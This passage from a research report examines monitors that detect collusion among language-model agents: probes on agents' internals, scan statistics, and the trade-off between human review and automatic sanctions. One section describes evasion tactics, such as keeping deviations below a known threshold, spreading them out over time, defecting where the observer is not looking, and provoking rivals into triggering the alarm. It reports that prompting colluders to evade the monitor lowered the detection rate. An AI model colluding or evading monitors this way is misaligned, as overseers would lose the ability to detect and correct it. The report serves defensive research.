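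Another probe was trained on agents that all had the same instruction and chose for themselves whether to follow it. This probe does respond to the agents' decision, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one episode in 1,000 contained an attempt, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be real (our calculation).

The public record gave much less warning. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier that knew which option each agent supported in every round caught only 5% of attempts. After the vote, a simple check for whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but the warning would have come too late.

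To find the subgroup, Mohsin and Rahman adapted a scan statistic, a method for locating an unusual cluster. For a possible group C of suspects among n agents, it calculates

S(C) = (average score inside C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

and picks the group with the highest value. If five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the first two together get 3.3, while either of them alone gets 2.0 (own arithmetic). The observer can therefore pool evidence from several colluders without knowing in advance how many there are. In the experiment, this method named the right agents before the vote, although again mostly by identifying who had received the instruction.

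Thresholds transferred poorly between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on the committee task, it gave 2.5% on a code-review task. A threshold set the same way on the code-review task gave 4.0% on the committee task. They also tested agents whose collusive goal came from training, with no instruction in the text. The best probe flagged every group with such agents, but it also flagged between 21% and 28% of the honest groups.

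These probes need access to every agent's internals, which Ghanem's observer lacks. Ghanem proposes combining evidence from wording, timing, tool calls and statistical links between agents' outputs and the results that collusion would affect. One test shuffles the agents' identities. If nobody colludes, the shuffled records should look like the real one. The proposal includes an adversary that keeps changing its code to avoid detection, but the published results are placeholders, so nobody knows yet how well the method works. Ghanem describes *Colosseum* (2026) as another method that uses only behaviour, through a measure of regret. Ghanem also cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* for the concern that safeguards built for one model at a time miss failures of the whole group.

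None of these studies reports how a switch detector performs on the moves of language-model agents that stop cooperating partway through a long interaction. Mohsin and Rahman list CUSUM as one way to combine scores over time, but their main live alarm uses only the latest round, and four rounds leave little time for evidence to build up. They also mention Tailor's 2025 method, which keeps the groups fixed and combines text-based tests over repeated runs.

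### How alarms change behaviour

Once an alarm has consequences, agents have a reason to avoid triggering it. An agent that knows the threshold can keep its changes too small for the test to detect, spread them out over time, or defect where the observer isn't looking. An agent might also provoke a rival into retaliating so that the rival triggers the alarm. Learning agents could develop such behaviour without planning to deceive, because training rewarded whatever avoided sanctions.

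Mohsin and Rahman measured a mild version of this. When they told the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. These agents were only following a prompt, so training agents against the monitor might have a larger effect.

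However, the OECD's background note argues that a cartel that adapts to a screen will probably be less efficient and harder to coordinate, and that it could be completely safe from detection only if it didn't raise prices at all. Adapting can also leave new traces. If cartel members avoid bidding close to the winner, another screen can look for the missing bids. The Swiss commission decided to publish its method because it expected deterrence to outweigh evasion.

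### Review or automatic sanctions?

Authorities mostly use screens to decide where to investigate. *Detecting Cartels*, a survey of the methods, finds it hard to imagine economic analysis alone discovering and prosecuting a cartel, but considers it useful for choosing industries to examine. Reviewers can look for causes a detector can't see, such as a supply shock, retaliation or a new convention, but this takes time and staff. With the detector whose alarms are right 8% of the time, they would examine about 12 alarms for every real breakdown (own arithmetic) and might start to dismiss them all.

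Automatic sanctions are faster, and agents that expect them have less to gain from defecting. Green and Porter's price wars deter cheating in this way, even though they punish firms that haven't cheated. But the firms in that model choose the trigger and the length of punishment so that cooperation remains worthwhile. An observer that copies the rule without knowing the agents' payoffs can't be sure that it will. Its sanctions will also change how the agents play, which can set off further alarms.

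The prisoner's dilemma payoffs illustrate when a fast response is worth the errors. Two agents earn 6 points a round together when they cooperate and 2 when they defect, so a real breakdown loses 200 points during a 50-round review. Suppose that automatically suspending both agents for 10 rounds would restore cooperation at once. The suspension forgoes 60 points, so it saves 140 when the alarm is real and loses 60 when it is false. With 11 false alarms for every real one, suspensions lose about 670 points for each 140 they save. The stricter threshold from the table above lowers the ratio to 1.25 false alarms for each real one, and the loss to 75 points for each 140 saved. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and ignore the cost of reviewers.

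In this example, automatic suspension would do more good than harm if at least about 30% of alarms were real. A permanent ban would need far better evidence, because the observer could not undo its mistakes. If 8% of a detector's alarms are real, an alarm is a good reason to start a review, and perhaps to take a small, reversible step such as recording more of the agents' messages during the review.
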